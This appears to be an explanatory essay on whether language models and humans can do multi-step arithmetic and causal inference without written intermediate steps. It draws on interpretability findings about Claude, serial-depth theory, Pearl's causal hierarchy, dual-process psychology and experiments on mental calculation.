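# Whether neural networks can perform multi-step calculation and causal inference without explicit intermediate steps

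## What does it mean to reason without intermediate steps?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time, computing each piece from all the text before it. On problems that take several stages, such as long sums, these models tend to do better if they write out the steps before they answer. Researchers call these written steps a chain of thought, and prompting models to produce one has been common since 2022. Researchers disagree about whether the steps carry out real calculation or add little to an answer the network could have reached without them. Most adults also work through a long sum, or the likely effects of a new policy, slowly and in stages, and it is not obvious whether they could do it any other way.

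A schoolchild solving (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 with a pencil writes down 21, then 42, then 49. An adult may do the same steps mentally and write nothing down, but could say afterwards that 21 and 42 came up on the way. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) gave the same problem to Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.5, which immediately answered 49 without showing any working.

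The researchers then examined the model with their Jacobian lens, which lists the words that a model's internal state makes it more likely to say, now or later. Partway through the computation, 21 rose to the top of that list, then 42, and at the end 49.

### Three senses of "step"

The child, the adult and the model all went through 21, but in different senses. A written step is text that the reasoner writes and can read back. A silent step is an intermediate result that a person is aware of and could report, but doesn't write or say. A computational step is an operation inside a brain or a network, whether or not anything can report it. All three went through 21 as a computational step, but for the child it was also a written step, and for the adult it was also a silent one.

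People cannot report most of the computational steps their brains carry out. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of reading, in which brain circuits turn lines and curves into words without the reader being aware of how. Psychologists say that a person has conscious access to information when they can report it and use it freely in reasoning. The term describes how the person can use the information and leaves open what having it feels like.

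Claude computed the 21 as an intermediate step without writing it down. Whether it also resembles a silent step is harder to say. Gurnee and colleagues argue that it does, since their lens picks out exactly the states that the model could put into words. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache find much of the parallel convincing, but they also mention earlier work from Anthropic in which a model's account of how it had added two numbers bore little relation to how it had done so.

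### How a model produces an answer

A model processes text as tokens, which may be short words, numbers, punctuation marks or fragments of longer words. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, splits "crookedly" into fragments that include "ook" and "edly". For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers, a vector called the residual stream. The model's layers use this vector as shared memory. Each layer in turn reads the vector, calculates something and writes the result back. Within a layer, the attention operation brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and another part calculates at each position separately.

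In the first layers, the vector encodes little more than which token is at that position. By the last layer it encodes a prediction, which one fixed multiplication turns into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. A forward pass is a single run through all the layers, from the text so far to the next token. Claude computed its 49 in one forward pass. The numbers 21, 42 and 49 were absent from the lens for roughly the first third of the layers, then rose together in its rankings until they separated about 71 percent of the way through. The lens ranked 21 highest at that point, 42 highest about eight percentage points later, and 49 highest only in the final layers. Gurnee and colleagues also replaced internal states at different depths to see where this changed the outcome, and the depths where it did matched those the lens had shown. This is better evidence than the lens readings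 alone, which could have picked up numbers that the model represented but never used.

Within a forward pass, information moves up through the layers and on to later positions, but never down, so lower layers cannot use a result computed in a higher one. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026) describes the only way around this in a standard model, which is to produce a token that enters at the bottom of the stack as part of the input to the next forward pass.

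Written steps work through this loop. If Claude had first written "4 + 17 = 21", the next pass would have begun with 21 already in the text, and every layer could have worked on the doubling. When it answered at once, 21 did not reach the top of the lens until less than a third of the layers remained. Similarly, when a question depends on two linked facts, a model sometimes retrieves the first too late for the remaining layers to retrieve the second. Tirosh and colleagues cite an experiment in which Biran and colleagues (2024) fed the late result back into an earlier layer, which corrected up to 66 percent of these failures.

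With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token passed through the loop can carry at most about 17 bits of information. That is enough for "21", and arithmetic may be well suited to being written out partly because its intermediate results are short and exact. But 17 bits is far too little for everything a residual stream holds, so the next pass must recompute anything else from it that the lower layers need.

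### Serial depth

Some calculations must be done one step at a time, while others can be partly done in parallel. To add 4 + 17 + 2 + 7, one person can add the first pair while another adds the second, and then one of them can add the two sums. That takes three additions but only two rounds. The problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 also has three operations, but it takes at least three rounds however many people help, because the doubling depends on the first sum and the final addition depends on the doubled sum. Rewriting it as 4 × 2 + 17 × 2 + 7 lets two people multiply at the same time, but two rounds of addition still follow.

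Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each operation needs the result of the one before. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines it precisely using circuits, which are diagrams of simple operations joined by wires. The depth of a circuit is the length of the longest path from an input to an output. The depth of a function is the smallest depth of any reasonably sized circuit that computes it.

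The limit on size matters because without it, a giant table of every possible question and its answer would count as a shallow circuit for almost anything. Someone who has memorised that (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 makes 49 can answer without working out 21 or 42. A reasoner has to find the sum before doubling it only if it is calculating, and an immediate correct answer does not by itself show that any calculation took place. The readings from inside Claude are therefore better evidence of whether it calculated than its score on the problem.

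A forward pass involves many operations in sequence. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives an upper bound of 21,235 sequential operations between one readable token and the next for Gemma 4 26B A4B, a recent model from Google. Each operation is tiny, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and a network may use many of them for what a person would count as one step. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how long a calculation the model can do without writing out intermediate steps.

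The depth of computation in a single forward pass is limited, and the limit is the same however hard the question is. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, point out that a longer input makes the computation wider without adding layers. Depth grows only when the model produces a token and takes it back in as input, so a model that writes a hundred tokens has processed its information through a hundred forward passes in sequence.

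### Causal inference

People seem to need steps for two kinds of reasoning, arithmetic and working out what causes what. In *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts the questions involved in the second kind into three levels. Association concerns what we can learn about one thing by observing another, such as what we can learn about a disease from a symptom. Intervention concerns what happens if somebody acts, such as whether my headache will go if I take aspirin. Counterfactual questions concern how past events would have gone if something had been different, such as whether it was the aspirin that stopped my headache. Information from a higher level can answer questions at a lower one, but not the reverse. A shop owner can't work out from sales records alone what would happen if she doubled a price, because customers may respond differently to the new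 price.

Philosophers often use the example of a barometer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) traces to Richard Jeffrey in 1969. When air pressure drops, the barometer reading falls, and soon afterwards there is a storm. A falling reading is therefore a good reason to expect a storm, but pushing the needle down does not cause one. Air pressure is a confounder, a common cause that makes two things correlate even if neither affects the other. Once the air pressure is known, the barometer reading does not improve the forecast.

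Some invented figures show how far apart the two answers can be. Let the pressure be low on 30 percent of days, let a storm follow on 80 percent of those days and on 10 percent of the others, and let the needle always follow the pressure. In the usual notation, where "do" marks an intervention:

P(storm | needle low) = 0.8

P(storm | do(needle low)) = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31

Someone who sees a low barometer needle learns that the pressure is low. Pushing the needle down gives them no information about the pressure, so the chance of a storm is the same as on an ordinary day.

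Weather records could not settle which answer applies. If the barometer's needle somehow drove the pressure, and the pressure then drove the storms, the correlations could be exactly the same as when the pressure drives both the needle and the storms. Only moving the needle by hand would distinguish the two cases.

Woodward (2007), in *Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective*, defines an intervention on one thing with respect to another as a change to the first that can affect the second only through the first. Lowering a barometer's reading by lowering the air pressure fails this test, because air pressure affects storms directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes a subtler failure, in which an experimenter watches the pressure and freely chooses to set the dial to match it. The dial still predicts storms but doesn't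 cause them. Setting it with a randomising device would remove the correlation. Pearl and Mackenzie make the same distinction in *The Book of Why*, where smoke is a sign of fire only if nobody has made the smoke on purpose.

A counterfactual about the barometer takes one more stage. The needle fell yesterday and a storm came, and the question is whether the storm would have come if somebody had held the needle up. The reasoner has to infer from what happened that the pressure was low, keep the pressure fixed, change only the needle, and then work out that the storm would still have come.

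Causal inference, like the sum, has intermediate results. Someone who goes straight from "low needle" to "storm" has skipped the pressure, and will correctly expect a storm when they see a low needle but wrongly expect to cause one by pushing the needle down. Answers to causal questions can also be memorised. Nearly everybody knows that barometers do not cause the weather, and a person or a model that has learned this can answer correctly without any inference about common causes. Unfamiliar examples are therefore a better test than the barometer.

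### Two questions, and why people come into them

Whether a reasoner needs intermediate results is a separate question from whether it must write them down. In Claude's sum, the model formed and used the intermediate results 21 and 42 without needing to write either. But this is a single problem with a serial depth of three, and a longer chain might not fit into one forward pass. To find the limit, researchers make a model answer without writing any steps first, then compare the result with what it achieves when it may write them.

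From the start, the argument for written intermediate steps has relied partly on how people solve problems. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) recommends such steps because a person solving a word problem typically breaks it into parts and solves each before giving the answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same reason and adds that schools teach children to work this way.

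Silent reasoning is a more informative human case than reasoning on paper. An adult who does the sum mentally has nothing to reread, so if they still need the 21, they must need the intermediate result itself rather than a written record of it. People can also report their silent steps, which gives experimenters evidence to study. According to Dehaene and Naccache, genuine introspection in humans is largely limited to slow computations done one after another, and mental arithmetic appears to be one of these. Psychologists class such work as Type 2 processing, which is slow and loads working memory, whereas Type 1 processing is fast and automatic. If people cannot calculate exactly or infer causes without Type 2 processing, one might conclude that a network that answers at once cannot do so either.

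Whether that conclusion holds depends partly on what in a network corresponds to a person's silent step. Dehaene and Naccache mention two candidates: successive layers, which carry out computations in sequence, as they did in Claude's sum, and successive tokens, which form a loop through which earlier results can return. If layers correspond to silent steps, a network may take every step a person takes and still answer at once. If tokens do, the human evidence suggests that the model would fail whenever it isn't allowed to write out intermediate steps.

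## What do dual-process accounts say about fast and slow thinking?

Dual-process theories in psychology divide thinking into Type 1 and Type 2 processes. Whether calculation and causal inference need Type 2 processing depends on what makes a process Type 2, and the leading theorists have revised their answer over the years.

### From William James to Type 1 and Type 2

In the late nineteenth century the psychologist William James distinguished associative thought, which only reproduces past experience, from true reasoning, which can deal with new situations. Peter Wason and Jonathan Evans proposed a modern version in 1975, drawing on a card puzzle of Wason's. Four cards show A, D, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must pick the cards they need to turn over to check whether every card with an A has a 3 on its other side. The answer is A and 7, since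 only an A paired with some other number can break the rule, but only around 10 percent of people choose it. Most pick A alone, or A and 3, apparently because those symbols appear in the rule, and then justify their choice by the logic of the task. Wason and Evans suspected that one process had picked the cards and another had supplied the reasons afterwards. If so, people can sincerely report unspoken reasoning steps that did not lead to their answer.

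Steven Sloman distinguished associative from rule-based reasoning in 1996. In 1999 Keith Stanovich collected about a dozen such theories and gave the two kinds of thinking they described the neutral labels System 1 and System 2, which Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) made famous. By then critics were complaining that the theories were vague and that a single process could explain the same data. Evans and Stanovich defended the theories in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (2013). They wrote "type" instead of "system" because "system" suggests that each kind of thinking happens in a single place in the brain. Type 1 in particular includes processes that have little to do with one another, such as emotional reactions, conditioning and well-practised skills.

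### What defines each type

Evans and Stanovich separate the features that define each type from those that merely tend to accompany it.

| | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defining features | Autonomous; makes little demand on working memory | Loads working memory; supports thinking about what is not the case |
| Features that tend to go with them | Fast, parallel, unconscious, associative, prone to bias | Slow, serial, conscious, rule-based, more often correct |

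An autonomous process runs whenever its trigger appears, whether or not the person wants it to. Someone who sees a familiar word, for example, can hardly help reading it. The defining ability of Type 2 processing is cognitive decoupling, Stanovich's term for keeping a supposition separate from what one believes. A shop owner who wonders what would happen if she doubled a price has to hold the imagined price in mind without confusing it with the real one, which takes up working memory.

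Type 2 processing is usually slow, conscious and done one step at a time, but these features are not part of its definition. They are common because working memory is small. An adult who has to remember 21 while doubling it can't do much else at the same time. A fast process is not necessarily Type 1, and both types can have conscious and unconscious parts.

Correctness doesn't define either type of process. Evans and Stanovich call it a persistent fallacy that Type 1 processes cause all errors and Type 2 processes always correct them. People's quick responses are often right when practice has taught them useful cues. These responses tend to go wrong when there are no such cues, or when someone else, such as an advertiser, has arranged the cues to exploit people. A person can also deliberate at length and still get the answer wrong.

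### The bat-and-ball problem

Shane Frederick published the Cognitive Reflection Test in 2005. It has three short problems, each with a tempting wrong answer, and the best known goes like this: a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, so how much is the ball? Most people think of 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. If the ball costs x dollars, the bat costs x + 1.00, and so:

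x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10

2x = 0.10

x = 0.05

The ball costs 5 cents. Only 32 percent of participants get this right, according to a meta-analysis of 118 studies cited in the forum post *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited*. People seem to split $1.10 into $1 and 10 cents and overlook the words "more than". Most educated adults have solved equations like this at school, so their errors are unlikely to come from not knowing the mathematics.

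Response times fit the idea that the right answer needs slow thought. In *Slower is not always better*, people who answered correctly took longer than those who said 10 cents. But they may have started on the algebra straight away, rather than thinking of 10 cents first and then correcting themselves. *Fast logic?* (Bago and De Neys, 2017) makes this point about similar data.

*Does the Cognitive Reflection Test Work with Chinese College Students?* reports average accuracy on bat-and-ball problems of 68 percent in an online questionnaire, 87 percent when students took the test in person with pen and paper, and 68 percent under time pressure. Writing may not explain the higher in-person accuracy, because those students also differed from the others in setting and pace.

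### Correction or competition

Evans, Stanovich and Kahneman all hold what Evans calls a default-interventionist view. On this view, Type 1 processing first produces the answer "10 cents", and the person gives that answer unless something makes them doubt it. If something does, they may use Type 2 processing to suppress that answer and work out the algebra instead, provided they have the ability and motivation.

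In Sloman's parallel account, fast and slow processing both begin as soon as a person reads the problem, and the person has to resolve any conflict between the two answers. Someone who answers "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem may therefore have already begun working out the correct answer, 5 cents. Evans and Stanovich object that the fast process would have to wait for the slow one before the person could notice a conflict. They also think working memory is too limited to use on every problem.

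Both views assume that two types of thinking exist. Evans and Stanovich's evidence for this comes partly from a task in which people judge whether a conclusion follows from its premises. One argument says that no addictive things are inexpensive and some cigarettes are inexpensive, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true but does not follow, and 71 percent of participants accepted it. Only 56 percent accepted a valid argument that some vitamin tablets are not nutritional.

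Time pressure or a memory load makes people less accurate on such arguments and more reliant on whether they believe the conclusion. This suggests that these burdens disable one process and leave another to produce the answer. If they only made the task harder, people would guess more, and their beliefs would matter less. A critic can reply that people have a single process with easy and demanding rules, and use the easy ones under either burden. Evans and Stanovich answer with brain imaging, in which different regions are active when people follow logic and when they follow belief.

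### Answering twice

In 2011 Valerie Thompson and colleagues introduced a more direct way to find out what people think of first. Participants read a problem and give the first answer that comes to mind, then see the problem again and take as long as they like to give a final answer. Thompson's participants rarely changed their answers, so those who ended up correct had mostly been correct from the start. But they may have ignored the instructions and deliberated before giving their first answer.

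Bago and De Neys tried to rule this out in four experiments. They only told one group to answer at once, and gave another a strict deadline, another a memory task, and the last both. *Adieu Bias* describes a typical version, in which participants have three seconds to answer while remembering where four dots were in a three-by-three grid.

In one of the problems, an event has 995 I.T. technicians and 5 boxers, and the participant has to guess the job of an attendee described as strong. Technicians outnumber boxers 199 to 1, so "technician" is the better guess unless a boxer is more than 199 times as likely as a technician to be described as strong. The description still makes "boxer" tempting.

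The magazine The Psychologist reports that participants were right from their first answer around 30 percent of the time, and corrected a wrong first answer only about 10 percent of the time. So about three-quarters of the correct final answers were already correct at the first response. This conflicts with the default-interventionist view, on which people should be wrong first and then either stay wrong or correct themselves. Some of the correct first answers could have been lucky guesses, but people gave them quickly and with high confidence, and the results hardly changed with the deadline or the memory task.

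Bago and De Neys (2019) later studied the bat-and-ball problem itself. The seven studies in *The Smart System 1* again cast doubt on the idea that people reach the right answer by correcting a wrong one.

Deliberation still helps somewhat. *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2023) cites a large study by Lawson, Larrick and Soll in which limiting deliberation lowered accuracy from 62 to 52 percent across many classic problems.

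### Logical intuitions

Researchers call these quick correct responses logical intuitions, meaning fast responses that agree with logic or probability, however the person arrived at them. The experiments don't establish that people carry out logical reasoning very fast, although the name suggests it.

De Neys thinks most correct intuitions come from practice. Suppose a player wins a prize for drawing a red marble, and can choose between a tray of 10 marbles with one red and a tray of 100 with nine red. The small tray gives the better chance, 10 percent against 9, but many people choose the tray with more red marbles. Adults learned to compare fractions at school, and after enough practice the comparison may come to mind unprompted.

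People may also respond to surface features that valid arguments usually have, without checking whether the argument is valid. Participants who immediately give a correct answer often struggle to explain it, and explain it better after they have had time to think.

Raoelison and De Neys (2019), in *Do we de-bias ourselves?*, repeatedly gave people bat-and-ball problems. Most kept getting them wrong, both at first and after deliberation. The few who worked out the solution gave correct first answers on later problems. By then they no longer needed the whole equation, since they could subtract the difference from the total and halve the result. A correct answer in three seconds is therefore poor evidence that someone has silently worked through the equation.

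Intelligence seems to matter more for getting the first answer right than for correcting a wrong one. Raoelison, Thompson and De Neys, in *The smart intuitor*, found that cognitive capacity correlated at 0.44 with correct first answers and at 0.22 with later corrections. One explanation is that more able people have practised the relevant rules until applying them became automatic.

Even people who give the tempting answer often seem to notice that something is wrong. They take longer and feel less confident than they do on a version where the tempting answer is also correct, such as an event with 995 boxers and 5 technicians. According to *Conflict Detection and Logical Complexity*, critics reply that the two versions differ in content or format, which could explain the hesitation.

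No one can be certain that a deadline prevents all deliberation. *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition* notes that researchers have not established how much time or memory load marks the point at which deliberation begins. De Neys accepts that a sceptic can always say the conditions were too easy to rule out deliberation. He replies that the older experiments, which seemed to show that correct answers need deliberation, used the same kinds of deadline and memory load, usually one at a time.

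### Do the two lists line up?

Theorists broadly agree on which features belong to which type of thinking, and Evans (2008) called their descriptions remarkably consistent. Keren and Schul (2009) objected that the features often do not occur together. For example, a practised reader recognises a word quickly and involuntarily but is fully aware of it. Six pairs of opposing features, such as fast and slow, can combine in 2⁶ = 64 ways, and Kruglanski and Gigerenzer (2011) argued that a theory of two types would allow only two of them. Melnikoff and Bargh (2018) repeated the criticism, writing that nobody had shown that the features align.

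Evans and Stanovich had already conceded much of this in 2013. They agreed that the features do not always occur together, but said that no serious theorist had claimed they did, and that dividing thinking into types requires only one property that reliably separates them. A group that included both of them gave Melnikoff and Bargh much the same answer.

The reply is logically sound, but it leaves the theory with weaker claims than the popular version. If speed and awareness only typically accompany each type of thinking, then knowing that an answer came quickly or unconsciously is not enough to tell which type produced it. The narrower theory is easier to test, though, because an experimenter can load working memory and see which abilities suffer.

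Some critics thought the default-interventionist model had narrowed too far. The commentary *Only One?* (2013) argues that it ends up close to the single-process account it was meant to refute. *Why It Matters* (2013) is more favorable, but suggests that Type 2 processes may also start automatically and differ from Type 1 processes in needing working memory to finish. If so, a person could start a calculation without meaning to but be unable to finish it while distracted.

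### De Neys's proposal and the replies

De Neys accepts the difference between intuition and deliberation but rejects what he calls exclusivity, the assumption that some answers are available only through deliberation. He bases this partly on the two-response experiments and partly on a puzzle about how people know when to start deliberating. On the default-interventionist view, deliberation starts when the intuitive answer conflicts with the deliberate one. But the deliberate answer does not exist until the person has deliberated, so the conflict cannot be what made them start.

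His solution is that the conflict arises between two intuitions. "10 cents" and "5 cents" may both come to mind automatically, with strengths I₁ and I₂ between 0 and 1. The person's uncertainty is then

U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|

and deliberation begins when U passes a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and "10 cents" has a strength of 0.9. If "5 cents" has a strength of 0.3, then U is 0.4, and the person gives the wrong answer without further thought. If practice has raised "5 cents" to 0.7, U is 0.8, and they stop to think. When no answer comes to mind, both strengths are zero, U is 1, and deliberation is the only way forward. Deliberation then changes the strengths, and ends when U has fallen below the threshold again.

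De Neys presents this as a working model and points out some of its gaps. For example, two very weak intuitions (strength 0.1) produce as much uncertainty as two strong ones (0.9), but it is doubtful that people would spend effort on the weak pair. He also admits that there is little direct evidence so far that practice creates the logical intuitions.

The journal published his article with more than thirty replies. One argued that De Neys had attacked too strong a version of exclusivity, and that researchers would do better to ask which judgments are likely to come from intuition or deliberation. Feiman (2023) argues in *Conflict Paradigms Cannot Reveal Competence* that almost all the experiments set two answers against each other, and that the way one process interferes with another reveals little about what either can do by itself. This matters for arithmetic, because most sums have no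 tempting wrong answer. People may fail the bat-and-ball problem because "10 cents" is tempting, rather than because they have difficulty calculating quickly.

Frankish (2023), in *Toward dual-process theory 3.0*, supports De Neys and further suggests that System 1 generates and sustains System 2 thinking. If so, a slow calculation is largely a series of fast processes, and the two types of thinking differ in how a person links those processes.

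### Predictions for calculation and causal judgment

De Neys uses two multiplications to show what the accounts predict for arithmetic. Adults immediately recall that 3 × 10 is 30. For 220 × 30, most have to multiply 22 by 3 to get 66, then put back the two zeros to get 6,600, remembering each result as they go. A child of eight may have to work out even 3 × 10 by adding tens. So whether a problem needs Type 2 processing depends on what the person has already learned as well as on the problem.

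A memory load should therefore impair performance on 220 × 30 more than on 3 × 10. Pencil and paper should help with the longer calculation by storing intermediate results, but the theory does not imply that writing is necessary. Logical intuitions do little to weaken the prediction about memory load, because someone can favour the better tray of marbles without calculating an exact intermediate result. Psychologists have also used chaining experiments to test whether people can carry a result from one operation into the next without being aware of it.

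Applied to causal judgment, Evans and Stanovich's definitions separate learning associations from imagining what would happen. They class conditioning and implicit learning as Type 1, so a distracted person should still be able to learn that a low barometer needle comes before a storm. To work out what would happen if they pushed the needle down, the same person has to imagine a low needle on a day of high pressure and keep that separate from what they have observed. This is hypothetical thinking, which should need working memory. People under a memory load should therefore forecast from the needle about as well as before, but more often think that pushing it down would cause a storm.

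Experiments on blocking test a related prediction. In these experiments, people under memory load have to discount one possible cause because another already accounts for the effect. De Neys's version of the dual-process account adds an exception for experience. A mechanic who has traced the same fault many times may immediately judge the effect of replacing a part, even while distracted, and need to deliberate only when the engine is unfamiliar.

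## Does exact calculation in people need deliberate steps?

Most adults can tell at a glance that 17 × 24 is not 900 and can recall that 6 × 7 is 42, but few can find the exact value of 17 × 24 without going through several steps. Estimating, recalling a learned fact and working out a new answer are separate abilities, so speed at the first two is poor evidence that people can calculate without steps.

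One way to work out 17 × 24 is to multiply 17 by 20 to get 340, multiply 17 by 4 to get 68, and add the two to get 408. The multiplications rely mostly on learned facts. The hard part is remembering 340 while working out 68, and then adding them.

### Estimating, recalling and working out

In 1999 Stanislas Dehaene, Elizabeth Spelke and colleagues taught Russian-English bilinguals new sums in one of their two languages. Participants had to choose the exact answer for some sums and the closer of two rough answers for others. When tested in the other language, they were slower on the exact sums they had practised but not on the approximate ones. Practice with exact sums also helped little with new ones. In brain scans, exact addition activated areas involved in associating words, while approximate addition activated areas involved in processing space and quantity.

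People therefore seem to remember exact sums partly as words, and to estimate with a sense of quantity that does not depend on language. Estimation may not even require awareness. *Activation of the intermediate sum in intentional and automatic calculations* (Abramovich and Goldfarb, 2015) cites evidence that people can pick up something like the average of several digits without knowing they have seen them.

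Holding extra information in memory can slow the recall of simple facts, but it usually disrupts calculation more. In 2001 Mark Ashcraft and Elizabeth Kirk had students add numbers while remembering either two or six letters. Remembering six letters hurt performance most on sums with a carry, such as 27 + 15, where the person has to keep a 1 in mind while adding the next column. Fürst and Hitch (2000) found that a distracting task impaired performance more when a sum had more carries. Merely repeating a word aloud had little effect if the numbers stayed in view, but it did interfere when people also had to remember the numbers. These results are roughly what one would expect from Evans and Stanovich's definition of Type 2 processing.

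### Feeding one result into the next

Someone who carries a digit has to store a number and also use the result of one operation as the input to another. Sackur and Dehaene (2009), in *The cognitive architecture for chaining of two mental operations*, studied this chaining in about the smallest calculation that needs it. Participants saw a digit, added or subtracted 2, and then judged whether the result was larger or smaller than 5. Each operation is easy for an adult, so any difficulty must come mostly from connecting them.

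The participants worked roughly in sequence, but they began the comparison before they had finished the addition. At first they compared the digit on the screen, rather than the sum, with 5. Suppose the digit is 4 and the instruction is to add 2. The right answer is "larger", because 6 is more than 5, but comparing 4 with 5 favours "smaller". If the digit is 8, starting early favours the right answer, because 8 and 10 are both larger than 5.

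Sackur and Dehaene conclude that chaining operations is slow, effortful and imperfect. In later experiments, people took longer over two chained operations than over two unrelated ones, and their times varied more.

The researchers then repeated the task with digits that participants could not consciously see. They used masking, in which other shapes appear immediately around a very brief image and keep the person from noticing it. Participants had to guess even if they had seen nothing. Their guesses were better than chance when they only had to add or only had to compare, but not when they had to add and then compare.

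Other experiments show people performing a single operation on an unseen number. Lecture slides from the Collège de France (2009) describe one by Naccache and Dehaene, in which a hidden number came just before a visible one that participants had to judge. Participants responded 22 milliseconds faster when both numbers called for the same response. The difference was still 10 milliseconds for hidden numbers that never appeared visibly in the experiment, so people had not merely learned to connect certain shapes with certain keys. It is less clear whether an unseen problem can trigger recall of a multiplication fact. An earlier study found that a hidden "2 × 3" made people quicker to name 6, but *No Influence of Masked Priming on the Multiplication Fact Retrieval* (Didino, Brandtner and Knops, 2022) found no effect when participants had to check whether a given result was correct.

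There is a duller explanation for why the chain fails. A masked digit leaves only a faint trace, and errors build up from one operation to the next. Suppose, with invented figures, that each operation comes out right 60 percent of the time when guessing would give 50, and that two errors cancel. The chain would then come out right with probability

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

An experimenter would need thousands of trials to tell that from guessing. People might therefore be able to chain steps without awareness even if they appear unable to. One reason to doubt this is that chaining is slow and error-prone even when the digit is in plain view and the trace is strong.

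Sackur and Dehaene explain their finding by proposing that a result must be consciously accessed before another process can use it, as the global workspace theory of consciousness would predict. In *A spiking neural architecture for conscious chaining of mental operations*, Chateau-Laurent, Eliasmith and Thill (2020) simulated neurons organized this way, and the simulation performed three tasks with different chains of operations. This shows that such a mechanism could work, though not that the brain uses it.

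### Why one step at a time?

Much of the brain works in parallel, so it is not obvious why people should have to calculate in sequence. In *Parsing a Cognitive Task*, Sigman and Dehaene (2005) looked for the part of a mental task that cannot overlap with another task. Their participants judged whether a number was above or below 45 and whether a tone was high or low, with a varying delay between the two. Sigman and Dehaene assumed that each judgment involves perceiving, deciding and responding. They slowed perception by spelling the number out as a word, the decision by choosing a number near 45, and the response by asking for two taps instead of one.

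Suppose only decisions have to happen one at a time, and the number follows the tone almost immediately. A spelled-out number should then add no time, because the person can read it while still deciding about the tone. A number near 45 should add its full delay, because the person cannot start deciding about the number until the decision about the tone has ended. The results matched these predictions. The decision was also the main source of variation in response times. In a separate experiment with the number task alone, tapping twice added 249 milliseconds to the average and hardly changed the spread, while a number near 45 added only 41 milliseconds but increased the standard deviation by 19 milliseconds.

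Comparing a number with 45 is much simpler than multiplying, and the experiment does not show that all the operations in a calculation must be done one at a time. If they must, the bottleneck would explain why people find 17 × 20 and 17 × 4 one after the other. If each multiplication counts as one operation, the problem has a serial depth of only two, because neither product depends on the other and only the addition has to wait. A person working alone still takes three steps in a row. Some of the slowness of human calculation would then come from the bottleneck rather than from the problem itself.

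### Steps too fast to notice

Adults may go through a sequence of operations even for sums they feel they know without calculating. In *Finger Tracking Reveals the Covert Stages of Mental Arithmetic*, Pinheiro-Chagas, Dotan and colleagues (2017) asked thirty adults to answer single-digit sums by sliding a finger across a tablet to the answer on a line from 0 to 10. Each problem appeared only after the finger started moving, so the finger's path showed where the person was heading at each moment.

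People first moved towards the larger number and then veered gradually towards the answer. For 9 − 8, the average path first matched the path for 9 − 0, then 9 − 1, then 9 − 2, and so on. Each additional unit subtracted delayed the turn by about 60 milliseconds. When an addition began with the smaller number, as in 2 + 7, people still moved towards the 7 first. They were also 14 milliseconds slower than when the larger number came first, perhaps because they had to reorder the two.

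Pinheiro-Chagas and colleagues conclude that people start at the larger number and move along a mental number line by the size of the smaller one. Average paths can look gradual even if people jump straight from one target to the next at different moments, and pointing at a line may encourage people to imagine one. But the total times followed the same pattern as in earlier experiments where people answered aloud. If this interpretation is right, adults get from 9 to 1 through a series of steps so quickly that they would find it very hard to report each one, which suggests that a process can be serial without the person being aware of every step.

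### The dispute over unseen sums

Sklar, Levy and colleagues (2012) made the most direct challenge to the idea that chaining steps needs conscious access. In *Reading and doing arithmetic nonconsciously*, they claimed that people can solve sums such as 9 − 3 − 4 without knowing that they have seen one. Someone who solves this sum in order first gets 6, then has to subtract 4 from it to get 2.

Masking works only with very brief images, which leaves little time to calculate. Sklar and colleagues instead used continuous flash suppression, which shows a still image to one eye and rapidly changing patterns to the other. The person is aware only of the patterns, sometimes for several seconds. In the experiments with three-number sums, the still image was a sum such as 9 − 3 − 4, and the patterns were rows of random Hebrew letters that changed ten times a second. Participants then read aloud a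 visible number. If they had solved 9 − 3 − 4, they should have been quicker to read 2 than 3.

| Hidden problem | Time on screen | People tested | People analysed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-number sums | 1.7 or 2 seconds | 42 | 17 | Faster reading of the answer for subtraction, no effect for addition |
| Three-number sums | 1 or 1.3 seconds | 65 | 30 | Faster reading of the answer for subtraction, no effect for addition |
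| Two-number additions | 0.8 seconds | 56 | 33 | Fewer errors when the answers matched (3.2 against 4.4 percent) |

The lack of an effect for addition is odd, because addition is easier. Sklar and colleagues suggested that people had solved the additions early and that the answers had faded before the visible number appeared, but shortening the exposure still produced no effect. In the experiment where addition did have an effect, participants saw a hidden problem such as 8 + 7 and then judged whether a visible sum such as 9 + 6 = 15 was correct. Most adults know 8 + 7 by heart, so the result could come from recall and isn't evidence that people chained steps together.

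The timing raises a further doubt. With the shorter exposures, the visible number appeared at most 1.8 seconds after the hidden sum appeared. In a pilot experiment with visible sums, people took 2.2 seconds on average to solve subtractions, although this includes the time they needed to respond.

The most serious criticism is about which participants Sklar and colleagues excluded. To find out who had seen the hidden sums, they afterwards asked participants whether the first digit of further hidden sums was odd or even. They excluded everyone who did significantly better than chance or reported seeing the sums, which removed 25 of the 42 participants in the first experiment. Shanks (2016) argues in *Regressive research* that selecting people this way can make an unconscious effect appear where none exists.

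A score on an awareness test depends partly on luck, so someone who glimpsed the sums may still score low, and the researchers will then count that person as unaware. The same person would probably score higher in another session, an example of regression to the mean. If glimpsing the sums made this person quicker to read the answers, the extra speed will look like unconscious arithmetic.

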